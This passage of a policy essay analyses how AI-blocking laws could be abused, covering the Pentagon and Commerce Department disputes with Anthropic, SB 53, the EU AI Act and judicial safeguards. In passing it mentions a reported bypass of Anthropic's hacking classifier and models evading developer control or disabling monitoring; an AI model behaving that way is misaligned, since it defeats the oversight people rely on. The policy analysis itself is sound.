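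The form of the order fits much less well. A trick for getting round safeguards works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the letter would have let the American keep using it. If other companies' models had the same weakness, their developers should have received letters too. Such letters are secret, so perhaps they did.

This account is harder to apply to the Pentagon, which gave itself six months to remove software it called an urgent threat. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's new Mythos model by April.

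The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence for the view, which Patel holds, that officials will misuse any power they get. Hegseth applied laws meant for saboteurs to a company that had openly refused a contract term, threatened it with a law that implied the opposite, and announced a boycott that his own lawyers later declined to defend. The D.C. Circuit's finding that he did not retaliate counts against this reading, but it is only partly reassuring because the same judges held that an honest supplier can qualify as a supply chain risk.

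The export order is weaker evidence of this kind. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the earlier quarrel, but nobody has shown that it was. An official who only wanted to hurt the company might have kept the order in place for longer than 18 days.

Supporters of a proper statute read the same order as a sign that officials had no suitable tool. No law specified which models were too dangerous to sell, how much evidence the Commerce Department needed, or what Anthropic had to do to get its products back. Just Security wrote that without wider safety rules, the department might be left with only private, one-off orders. The government's demands were also hard to reconcile. In March it objected that Claude might refuse too much, and in June that people could get round its refusals. Each complaint may have been fair, since soldiers and the public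 need different things from a model, but no published rule specified which refusals the government wanted.

Anthropic draws the same lesson and wants Congress to pass a law it helped write. The Pentagon dispute shows that a statute is not enough. Both supply chain laws already had safeguards, including written findings and a search for milder measures, but Hegseth skipped some of them, and one of the two courts excused him.

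However, the wording of those laws seems to have made a difference. Anthropic's conduct was the same in both cases, but it won under the law about an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system and lost under the law about "any person" who might "manipulate" one. The cases also had different judges, who disagreed about the government's motives. But the appeals court, which sided with the Pentagon, said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so it accepted that this older wording might not have covered Anthropic.

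## Writing the scope so that it cannot be stretched

Two courts reached opposite results over the words "subvert" and "manipulate", so anyone drafting a law on dangerous information has reason to worry about single words. Careful wording makes it easier for a judge to see that an official has ignored the law, though it won't stop the official from doing so.

### Tools for drafters

The simplest tool is a closed list. The law names the harms it covers and avoids phrases such as "including but not limited to", so an official who wants to add a harm has to ask the legislature. Numerical thresholds also help, because "more than 50 deaths" leaves less to argue about than "serious harm", although an official can still exaggerate how likely a disaster is.

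A drafter can also write the idea of uplift into the law by requiring that the information give practical help beyond what people can get from public sources. British judges had to read the need for practical help into section 58 of the Terrorism Act, and they might not have done so.

Where possible, the law should depend on what a model measurably enables people to do, not on an official's opinion of its answers. For example, a company's supporters and critics can both check whether people with the model complete a laboratory task twice as often as people without it, but they have no similar way to check whether an answer is "dangerous".

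An express ban on punishing viewpoints is mostly a backstop in the United States, where courts would already strike down most orders that punished an opinion. It could matter a great deal in a country with weaker protection for speech. Officials seldom admit that they are punishing an opinion, so the ban works best alongside a duty to treat similar models alike. A company can then show unequal treatment by pointing to a competitor's model that the official left alone.

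The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests one more rule, that refusing a government request never counts as a risk. The government could still buy from another company. The rule needs careful wording, because people who fear losing control of AI worry about models that resist their operators. A safety law should cover a model that disables the software monitoring it, but not one that only declines to write a surveillance program.

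### California's definition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a closed list with numbers and an exclusion for public information. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

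- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An official could hardly fit an unwelcome political answer into this list. The definition also excludes information that people can get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). An analysis from the California State Assembly lists this exclusion among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

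The exclusion clearly applies if a chatbot repeats a paragraph from a virology textbook. It probably doesn't apply if the chatbot combines details from a hundred papers, or looks at a photograph of dying cells and explains what went wrong, because no public source has that answer in a similar form. This seems right, since much of what AI adds is finding and adapting information. An open-weight model is also a foundation model, so a company can't excuse its chatbot by showing that a free Chinese model gives the same answer. But this also means the law counts help that an attacker could get anyway.

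Such precise wording has odd results. A criminal who used a model to shut down hospitals but supervised every step would fall outside the part about cyberattacks. A model that helped 100 attackers kill ten people each would have contributed to 1,000 deaths without any single incident reaching the threshold.

SB 53 requires disclosure and does not restrict information. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. The attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation, but no official can stop a release under the Act. The Act can indirectly affect a model's answers, because a company must follow its own framework. If the framework promises to block help with weapons, the state can enforce that promise until the company changes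 it. The company then has 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it.

A hostile attorney general would probably start with the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which could support a lawsuit over a company's public comments. The Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so such a suit should usually fail, but the company would still have to pay for its defense. Another clause requires courts to construe the Act "liberally" to achieve its purposes. That does little harm in a law about disclosure, but legislators should not copy it into a law that lets officials block models.

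Some supporters of regulation think the Act is too weak. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The Act's computing-power threshold is already going out of date. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations a computer performs, counting later fine-tuning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training, so these models are not "frontier models" under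 the Act. According to a reply to that post, the Mythos and Fable models may still have used more. If any Anthropic model did, the company has to publish a framework, but it doesn't have to publish reports on the models below the threshold.

Specialised biology models such as Evo 2 fall outside the Act however much computing power they use, because it covers only general-purpose models.

### New York and Illinois

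New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exclusion for public information. New York's original version covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the bill with California's text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026.

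Illinois followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the state was the first to require independent safety audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor can publicly criticise a company but can't block its model.

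Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. They mainly require disclosure, as California's does, but each has a loosely worded clause that California's lacks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that enforces the Act. The items the Act then lists are harmless, such as the company's address and the names of its main owners, but a hostile official could use the open phrase to demand, for example, a list of users who had asked about organising protests. The Illinois law has nearly the same phrase.

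A court would probably reject that demand as unrelated to safety. The penalty for not filing, $1,000 a day or $365,000 a year, is also small for a company that earns over $500 million. But drafters could easily remove the problem by limiting the statement to the listed items and forbidding the office to ask what users typed.

These laws are hard to abuse partly because legislators gave officials so little power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. But a federal draft described in Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) would override all three states' frontier safety laws for three years.

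### Europe's open list

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power over models and defines the danger more loosely. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold (Sayssa, 2025, *Systemic risk*).

*Recital 110*, in the explanatory introduction to the European Union's AI Act, gives examples of systemic risks but states that the risks "are not limited to" those examples. Some resemble California's, such as serious harm to public health. Others include negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A recital doesn't create duties by itself, but judges use recitals to interpret the rest of a law. If a chatbot criticised the government before an election and got a fact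 wrong, an official could connect the answer to both the spread of false content and negative effects on democratic processes.

The legal scholar Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" instead of resolving uncertainty about AI. This supports the low marks that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave the EU for the term. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, describes systemic risks more narrowly, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact, but future officials might not read the Act that narrowly.

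Unlike the American state laws, the European Union's Act lets officials take a model off the market. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures from a developer "where necessary and appropriate". To request safety measures against a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The next line lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but does not repeat this condition. A judge might well require similar evidence for a recall, but the omission is strange. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request.

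The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models narrows these rules somewhat. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation concerns people's beliefs, so it would be the easiest to turn against political speech. The companies must also look for other systemic risks, so the code's list isn't closed either.

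### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, published in June, would let an American agency block models only over the four risks Amodei named: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which California's includes.

The proposal would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its computing threshold is lower than those in the state laws, so it would cover models they miss. Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

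The agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports or complete the required evaluation. It could also act if the outside evaluator was biased or unqualified, or lacked enough time or access. Otherwise, it could act only if the developer or the evaluator found that the developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards on. Remedies would range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

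One optional safeguard, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. An official who disliked a chatbot's politics could then act against it only if someone else found the model dangerous.

Amodei wrote in his essay that there "must be" protection against political favouritism. Under the framework, no developer may gain or lose "on grounds unrelated to the model's evaluation record or capabilities" in the four risk areas. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. This is good drafting, because a company would only have to prove that the reason for a decision was unrelated to the tests or the risks, not that an official had a political motive.

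But the framework presents this protection as one of several options that policymakers can combine as they choose, so a legislature could adopt the power to block models and leave out the rule against favouritism. Making the protection optional is a surprisingly weak position for a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted three months earlier.

The proposal has other gaps. It does not define "loss of control" or protect refusals, so Patel's imaginary official could still argue that a model which refuses orders is dangerous. It also suggests that a government agency might eventually replace the independent evaluators. The official who wanted to block a model might then control the finding as well, so "cabined discretion" would have very few limits.

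The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the proposal with one that OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator can't block a release. OpenAI's version gives a bad government less power to abuse, but it doesn't protect the public as well from a dangerous model.

| Text | Computing threshold (operations) | Harms covered | Can officials block a model? |
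|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ | Closed list | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10²⁶ | Closed list | No, but developers must file a statement to operate |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10²⁶ | Closed list | No, but developers must file a statement to operate |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ (presumption) | Open list | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10²⁵ | Four named risks | Yes, if lawmakers choose that option |

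### Rewriting a loose clause

Suppose a bill says, "The Secretary may block any AI model that threatens national security." A hostile official could misuse this clause in at least three ways.

During an unpopular war, a chatbot might tell users, perhaps correctly, that the army is losing. An official could call this a threat to morale, and therefore to national security, and block the model.

A company might refuse to let its model help with mass surveillance, as in Patel's example. An official could then threaten to take the model off the market until the company gives in.

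The official could also demand something impossible. People can find a way around almost any model's safeguards, so almost any model could count as a threat. In June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. An official could require that guarantee from a critic's company but not from a friend's.

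A tighter clause might look like this:

1. The agency may restrict a model only if published tests show that, with its safeguards on, it at least triples the chance that a person with basic scientific training could make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon able to kill more than 50 people, or carry out a cyberattack able to kill that many.
2. The tests must compare the model with everything else the public can use, including open-weight models.
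3. A restriction may cover only the kind of help that the tests measured, and may not apply to vetted researchers.
4. The agency must apply the same tests and limits to all models of similar ability.
5. The agency may not restrict a model because of an opinion that the model, its developer or its users express.
6. Declining a request, including a government's, is not evidence of danger. The government may still choose a different supplier.
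7. No official may use another national security law to restrict a model because of its answers or refusals.

Tripling is an arbitrary threshold, but it matters that it applies to the whole attack. In the earlier example, an attack has five steps, each with an independent 25% chance of success. If the law instead applied only when a model at least doubled the chance of success at some step, it would not cover a model that raised every step to 47%, even though that model would make completing all five steps more than 23 times as likely (0.47⁵ ÷ 0.25⁵). Testers can measure the steps separately with harmless stand-ins and then combine the results, though real steps may not be independent.

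The official who wanted to silence the chatbot about the war could not use these rules to do it. A report of a lost battle doesn't help anyone make a weapon, and the fifth rule protects opinions.

The surveillance threat fails under the sixth rule. The official could still cancel the company's contract, which is fair, since an army shouldn't have to buy a tool that won't do what it needs. But the seventh rule would bar the official from labeling the company a supply chain risk for refusing. The seventh rule is the least secure, because Congress could create an exception in a later law, and a president might claim a constitutional power to ignore the rule.

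The demand for perfect safeguards also fails, because a model passes if the help testers obtain from it stays below the limit. The testers should still try to get around the safeguards, as an attacker would. The fourth rule applies the same limit to the friend's company.

The official would probably turn to biology next. Growing ordinary human cells is a reasonable stand-in for one step in making a virus, and a good laboratory tutor would help people do it. The official could use such tests to restrict a model that mostly helps students. The third rule would keep that model's other answers available, so the official could hinder biology teaching but not political criticism. The official could also pick friendly testers, or test a critic's model first and never test anyone else's. Wording can't do much to prevent either abuse, because both depend on who runs the tests.

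Supporters of restriction could fairly object that, under the second rule, the release of one dangerous open-weight model would let every company offer the same help. California avoids this by not counting other AI models as public sources. A legislature has to choose between a rule that may restrict answers attackers can already get and one that a single careless developer can weaken for everyone. The open-weight comparison seems better for a power to block models, because blocking an answer freely available elsewhere burdens honest users and stops very few attackers. California's choice makes more sense for a duty to disclose risks.

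### What a closed list leaves out

The redraft would not cover a model that helped a terrorist coordinate hundreds of drones carrying ordinary explosives, a cyberattack that destroyed a country's banking records without killing anyone, or a model that escaped its developer's control. A legislature could add some of these now, but it can't list dangers that nobody has thought of. For loss of control, it could borrow from California's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model that deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" outside a test. Those words describe something the model did, so they would not cover a simple refusal.

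The safest fix is for the legislature to add to the list. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers. It can't make the changes itself, and it isn't required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's office may recommend changes to any part of the state's law in yearly reports starting in 2028. This division of work is sensible because experts can notice a new danger, but elected politicians have to defend adding it to the list.

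A closed list of dangers may also be too slow to update. Amodei warns that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to act. An agency could add dangers by regulation instead, but Mark and Scher think ordinary administrative procedure may also be too slow for AI, and if officials can add anything to the list, it is no longer really closed. A legislature could commit to voting quickly on each expert recommendation, which would reduce the delay without giving the agency the final decision.

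A short emergency power would cover the time before that vote. Under American drug law, for example, the attorney general can add a new drug to the list of controlled drugs for two years, with a possible third, to avoid an imminent danger to public safety. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power on a whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl, a drug that was killing tens of thousands of people a year. The order covered substances that nobody had tested or sold. Congress then extended the order repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025.

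Anyone who fears fentanyl will see this as a success, because officials acted quickly and Congress eventually agreed with them. The episode also shows how easily a temporary rule becomes permanent, and how an emergency order can cover far more than the substances that prompted it.

An emergency power over AI should therefore be narrower. Officials could use it only against a specific kind of practical help that could kill more than 50 people, and only for 90 days unless the legislature added that danger to the list. They could act before a full laboratory trial, but they would have to publish as much of their evidence as they safely could. The rules on opinions, refusals and equal treatment should still apply, because officials would find them easiest to ignore in an emergency.

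## Who decides, who checks, and how an order ends

Someone has to decide when to use an emergency power or any other power to block a model. The main candidates are a minister, an independent agency, a court, and private evaluators who hold a state licence. A bad government or a rich company could capture any of them, but some would take much longer to capture than others.

### A minister

A minister can act fastest. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), and the company had 90 minutes to comply (HSF Kramer, *License to Model*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by several departments and did not need one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications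 for export licences but don't have to sign off on letters like the one Anthropic received (S&P Global, 2026).

A bad government already largely controls a minister, since the president chose the minister and can dismiss one who disobeys. A company that wants to influence the decision only has to persuade the minister or the president. At the hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the models' guardrails before the letter went out. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also sells its own models. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. That may well be true, but he also said such evaluations are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center and the official who signed the letter are both part of the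 Commerce Department, so the testers and the official were not independent of each other.

### An independent agency

Lawmakers who distrust ministers have often given sensitive powers to a board whose members serve fixed terms. In the United States, such boards now have much less protection from the president. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed it. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises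 it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power, as the Supreme Court defines it, includes making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within an agency, and suing in the government's name. An agency that licensed AI models would probably do all three.

On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. The Court relied on a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the country's earliest national banks, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*. A new AI agency would have no similar tradition. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect specialist tribunals, such as the Tax Court, and lower-ranking officials appointed by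 department heads. Congress could perhaps put AI testers in the last group, but that would be risky.

Even if Congress can't protect an agency's members from being fired, it can still control how the agency acts. The Congressional Research Service's suggestions include requiring Senate approval of members, a minimum number present, and more than a bare majority to act. Suppose a board has five seats, three of them for the president's party, and needs four votes to block a model, so at least one member from the other party has to agree. A president could fire the two opposition members, as Trump did at the trade commission, but the remaining three still could not block anything. If the law instead required four-fifths of the sitting members, those three could block a model on their own. The law should therefore set a fixed number of votes.

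This protects only against a government that wants to block too much. A president who wanted to shield a friend's dangerous model could fire two members and leave the agency unable to act. Requiring the agency to publish its test results even when it lacks the votes to act would let state officials, customers and foreign governments respond.

A company would capture an agency more slowly, by hiring its staff and knowing more than they do. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei takes as his model for an AI agency, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. An AI agency might depend on companies even more, because so many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

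*Slaughter* binds only the American federal government. European Union law, for example, requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent. In 2014 the EU's top court ruled that Hungary had broken that law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early, but by then he had been out of the job for more than two years.

### A court

Courts are the hardest of the four for a bad government to capture quickly, because American federal judges serve for life. But a government can appoint its own judges over many years, and in the meantime it can withhold evidence as secret or withdraw an order just before a judge rules on it. A company can gain an advantage in court by hiring better experts than the government has, because a judge with no technical staff has to rely on what the two sides present.

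Courts are better suited to reviewing an order than to making the first decision, because judges can't run a testing programme and are slow. Anthropic went to the appeals court in Washington on 9 March 2026 over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The court took 30 days to refuse to pause the designation and 200 days to decide the case, even though it had agreed to move quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported.

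### Private evaluators with a state licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed using private evaluators. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking models, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed its targets. Amodei suggests this as an alternative to testing by a government agency.

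Private regulators can pay more than a government and change their tests faster, but companies may choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. An official American inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice when a regulator performs badly. It could do so for road accidents, because there are thousands of them a year, but probably not for epidemics. In the earlier invented example, AI raised the chance of at least one successful attack in a decade to about 3%. Lax regulators who allowed that increase would still look as good as careful ones in about 97 decades out of 100.

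An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. It isn't clear which change mattered most, because all of them were made together, but a government could copy them all for AI. As its version of the repeat measurements, it could occasionally give evaluators a model it already knew to be dangerous and see whether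 they noticed.

A bad government would control private evaluators through their licences. An evaluator that cleared a critic's model might have trouble renewing its licence, which would discourage others from clearing such models. Assigning evaluators at random would not prevent this, so the government should need a court's approval to take away a licence.

An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, treats creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings as separate problems. Officials who lack that authority turn to old emergency laws that don't fit, while those who have authority but no credible evaluator can impose remedies that no finding supports. This is a good reason to divide the work: licensed evaluators could test a model, an agency could decide whether to restrict it, and a court could review the decision. In a real emergency,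 a minister acting alone could order a pause of a few days. An abusive official would then need control of several bodies to keep a model off the market for long.

### The *Freedman* safeguards

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, and a court convicted him, although the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

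The Court allowed film licensing but required three safeguards. The censor must prove that the film is one the state may ban. Any restraint before a court rules must be brief and may only preserve the existing situation. And the court must decide promptly. Maryland had left it to the cinema owner to sue, a system under which a censor can usually keep a film off the screen without going to court. In an earlier case, the first court decision took four months and the film's final vindication six, by which time few people would still have wanted to see it.

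Vagle argued in October 2026 that any licensing system for model weights should have First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. The *Freedman* safeguards are the obvious choice, but courts might not require them unless a legislature does. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without these safeguards, because officials didn't consider what anyone planned to say. A judge who thought of weights as machinery might treat an AI licence the same way. Writing the safeguards into the law would give them to developers however a judge classifies weights, and would make the law more likely to survive if a later court decides that weights are speech.

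The rule about preserving the existing situation suits open-weight models well. Before publication, nobody outside the company has the weights, so a short delay does limited harm, while publication can't be undone. An order to switch off a chatbot already on sale should need more justification, because people are already using it and the order would change the existing situation.

The burden of proof is harder to apply to rare disasters. If wrongly releasing a model would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly blocking it, officials should block it whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. But a judge who asked whether the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would release one with a 40% chance of being dangerous. The law can avoid this by requiring the government to prove a test result rather than predict a disaster. Under the redrafted clause, for example,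 the government would have to prove that tests show the model triples an attacker's chance of success. The legislature would already have decided that this is dangerous enough to justify blocking the model.

Companies also have a constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes something that belongs to them. Mark (2025) argues in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the government therefore has to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. A law could grant that interest when the model passes its tests. To take the model off the market after that, the government would have to give the developer at least what the Supreme Court said Lisa Cook should have had: an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding.

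### Judges who hear one side

Review by a judge can also provide very little protection. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that normally hears only from the government, approved the bulk collection of phone records. From 1979 to 2012, it approved nearly 34,000 surveillance applications and rejected 11. These figures overstate its compliance, because the government often changes an application after the court's staff raise doubts. The court said that about a quarter of applications in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially.

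But the judges can only question what they see. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. A lawyer for Page would probably have spotted some of the errors immediately.

Court approval for the phone records programme expired about every 90 days, and more than a dozen judges renewed it over 30 times in total. The court first approved the programme in 2006 but did not write an opinion explaining why it was legal until August 2013, after Snowden's leak. Expiry dates and judicial review did little good when nobody argued against the programme and the court did not write down its reasons.

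In 2015 Congress told the court to appoint an outside lawyer in cases that raise important new legal questions, unless it finds this inappropriate. A court reviewing AI orders should always hear from an outside lawyer with a security clearance and from the company's lawyers. The surveillance law's emergency rule is worth copying. In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance without a judge's approval but has to apply to the court within seven days.

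### Rules for the government's own power

In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) points out that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain frontier AI companies, while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits. Londoño thinks this endangers protected expression and makes rules for the government as urgent as rules for the companies. Noble and McSherry (2026) make a similar complaint in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They call the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

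Requiring written reasons is the easiest way to limit officials. An official who has to explain an order the same day may notice that the explanation is weak, and a judge has something to review. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California called the Pentagon's record of its reasons for punishing Anthropic "slim". The reasons should come from whoever tested the model, since an official can always write a memo after issuing the order.

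Publication lets other people check an order, but secrecy is common in this area. Moloney (2025) found that the export control bureau's decisions to blacklist foreign firms are often opaque, slow and subject to only limited review by judges. According to Conner, it was unclear in October which models the administration's unpublished testing framework covered or who had access to it. Officials shouldn't publish a method for getting round a model's safeguards, but they can publish the order, its legal basis, the kind of danger, and what the company has to do to get the order lifted. The judge and the company's lawyers can see the rest in private.

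Equal treatment makes abuse harder, because an official who wants to punish one company must also restrict every similar model, including those made by the government's friends. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the June order, which targeted a single company, unprecedented. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly arrive in private letters to single companies instead of rules for everyone. In answer to a Republican's question, Kessler said he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. An administration that dislikes written rules may find private letters convenient, but the letters still regulate companies, without giving them a rule they can follow.

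An expiry date makes officials justify an order again, but renewal easily becomes a habit. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A renewal should require new test results and the approval of someone other than the official who issued the order. The company should also be able to ask for the order to end early, for instance if an open-weight model now gives the same help.

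The public should also learn why an order ended. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the June controls after a review with Anthropic, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. Another developer would want to know what had changed since 12 June, so that it could make the same changes before receiving a similar letter.

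Damages matter because canceling an order in court doesn't bring back customers who have left. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The main American law for challenging federal decisions doesn't allow money damages. In 2022 the Supreme Court also refused to let people sue individual federal officials for retaliating against their speech, so Congress would have to create that right.

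If officials had to pay damages personally, an honest one might hesitate during a real emergency. It would be better for the agency to pay from its own budget, and only for retaliation, not for honest mistakes. A claim for damages can also stop a government from avoiding a ruling by withdrawing the challenged rule or order. In 2021 the Supreme Court let a student continue a case against a Georgia college that had already dropped the speech rules he objected to, because he was still claiming a token sum for the past violation. A right to claim even one dollar might have produced a ruling on the June order.

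Limits on informal pressure are the hardest to write. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing scheme, which suggests that the scheme is not entirely voluntary. American courts forbid threats of this kind. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), all nine justices agreed that a gun rights group could sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it. But an appeals court later held that the regulator was immune from damages.

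Government pressure on companies is also hard to prove. The Supreme Court threw out *Murthy v. Missouri* in 2024 because the people suing could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. A law could require officials to record every request they make to an AI company about what its models say or when it releases them, and to publish the record within 30 days. Officials could still phone a company about an attack in progress. An official determined to hide a threat would not record it, but the missing record would then give the company evidence that the official had broken the rule.

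### The June order under these safeguards

Suppose these rules had applied in June 2026. A minister could order a pause immediately, but would have to publish reasons within 24 hours and take the case to court within three days. The court would have to rule within ten days, and the order would expire after 14 days unless the agency renewed it. The order could restrict only the dangerous kind of help, and would have to cover every model with the same weakness.

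The effect would depend on whether the reported way round Anthropic's safeguards was minor, as the company claimed, or serious.

| Safeguard | If the weakness was minor | If it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Same treatment for all firms | Probably no order | Competitors' models restricted too |
| Limits only on the dangerous help | Most uses continue | Programming help stops, other uses continue |
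| Public reasons within 24 hours | Experts can challenge them by 13 June | A little extra work |
| Court ruling within ten days | Order ends by 22 June | Order continues |
| Expiry after 14 days | Order ends by 26 June | The agency has to renew it |
| Review by other departments first | Might stop the order | Dangerous delay |

A requirement to treat companies equally would probably have changed the outcome most. If other companies' models had the same minor weakness, officials would have had to either restrict much of the American AI industry or leave Anthropic alone. The requirement would have made no difference if only Anthropic's models had the weakness.

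Limiting the order to dangerous help would have mattered in either case. The actual order depended on nationality, and everyone lost both models. An order to stop help with programming would have been easier to carry out, and would hardly have affected a teacher using Fable 5 to plan history lessons. Such an order might have had to be fairly broad, because someone had apparently found a way past the classifier supposed to recognise hacking.

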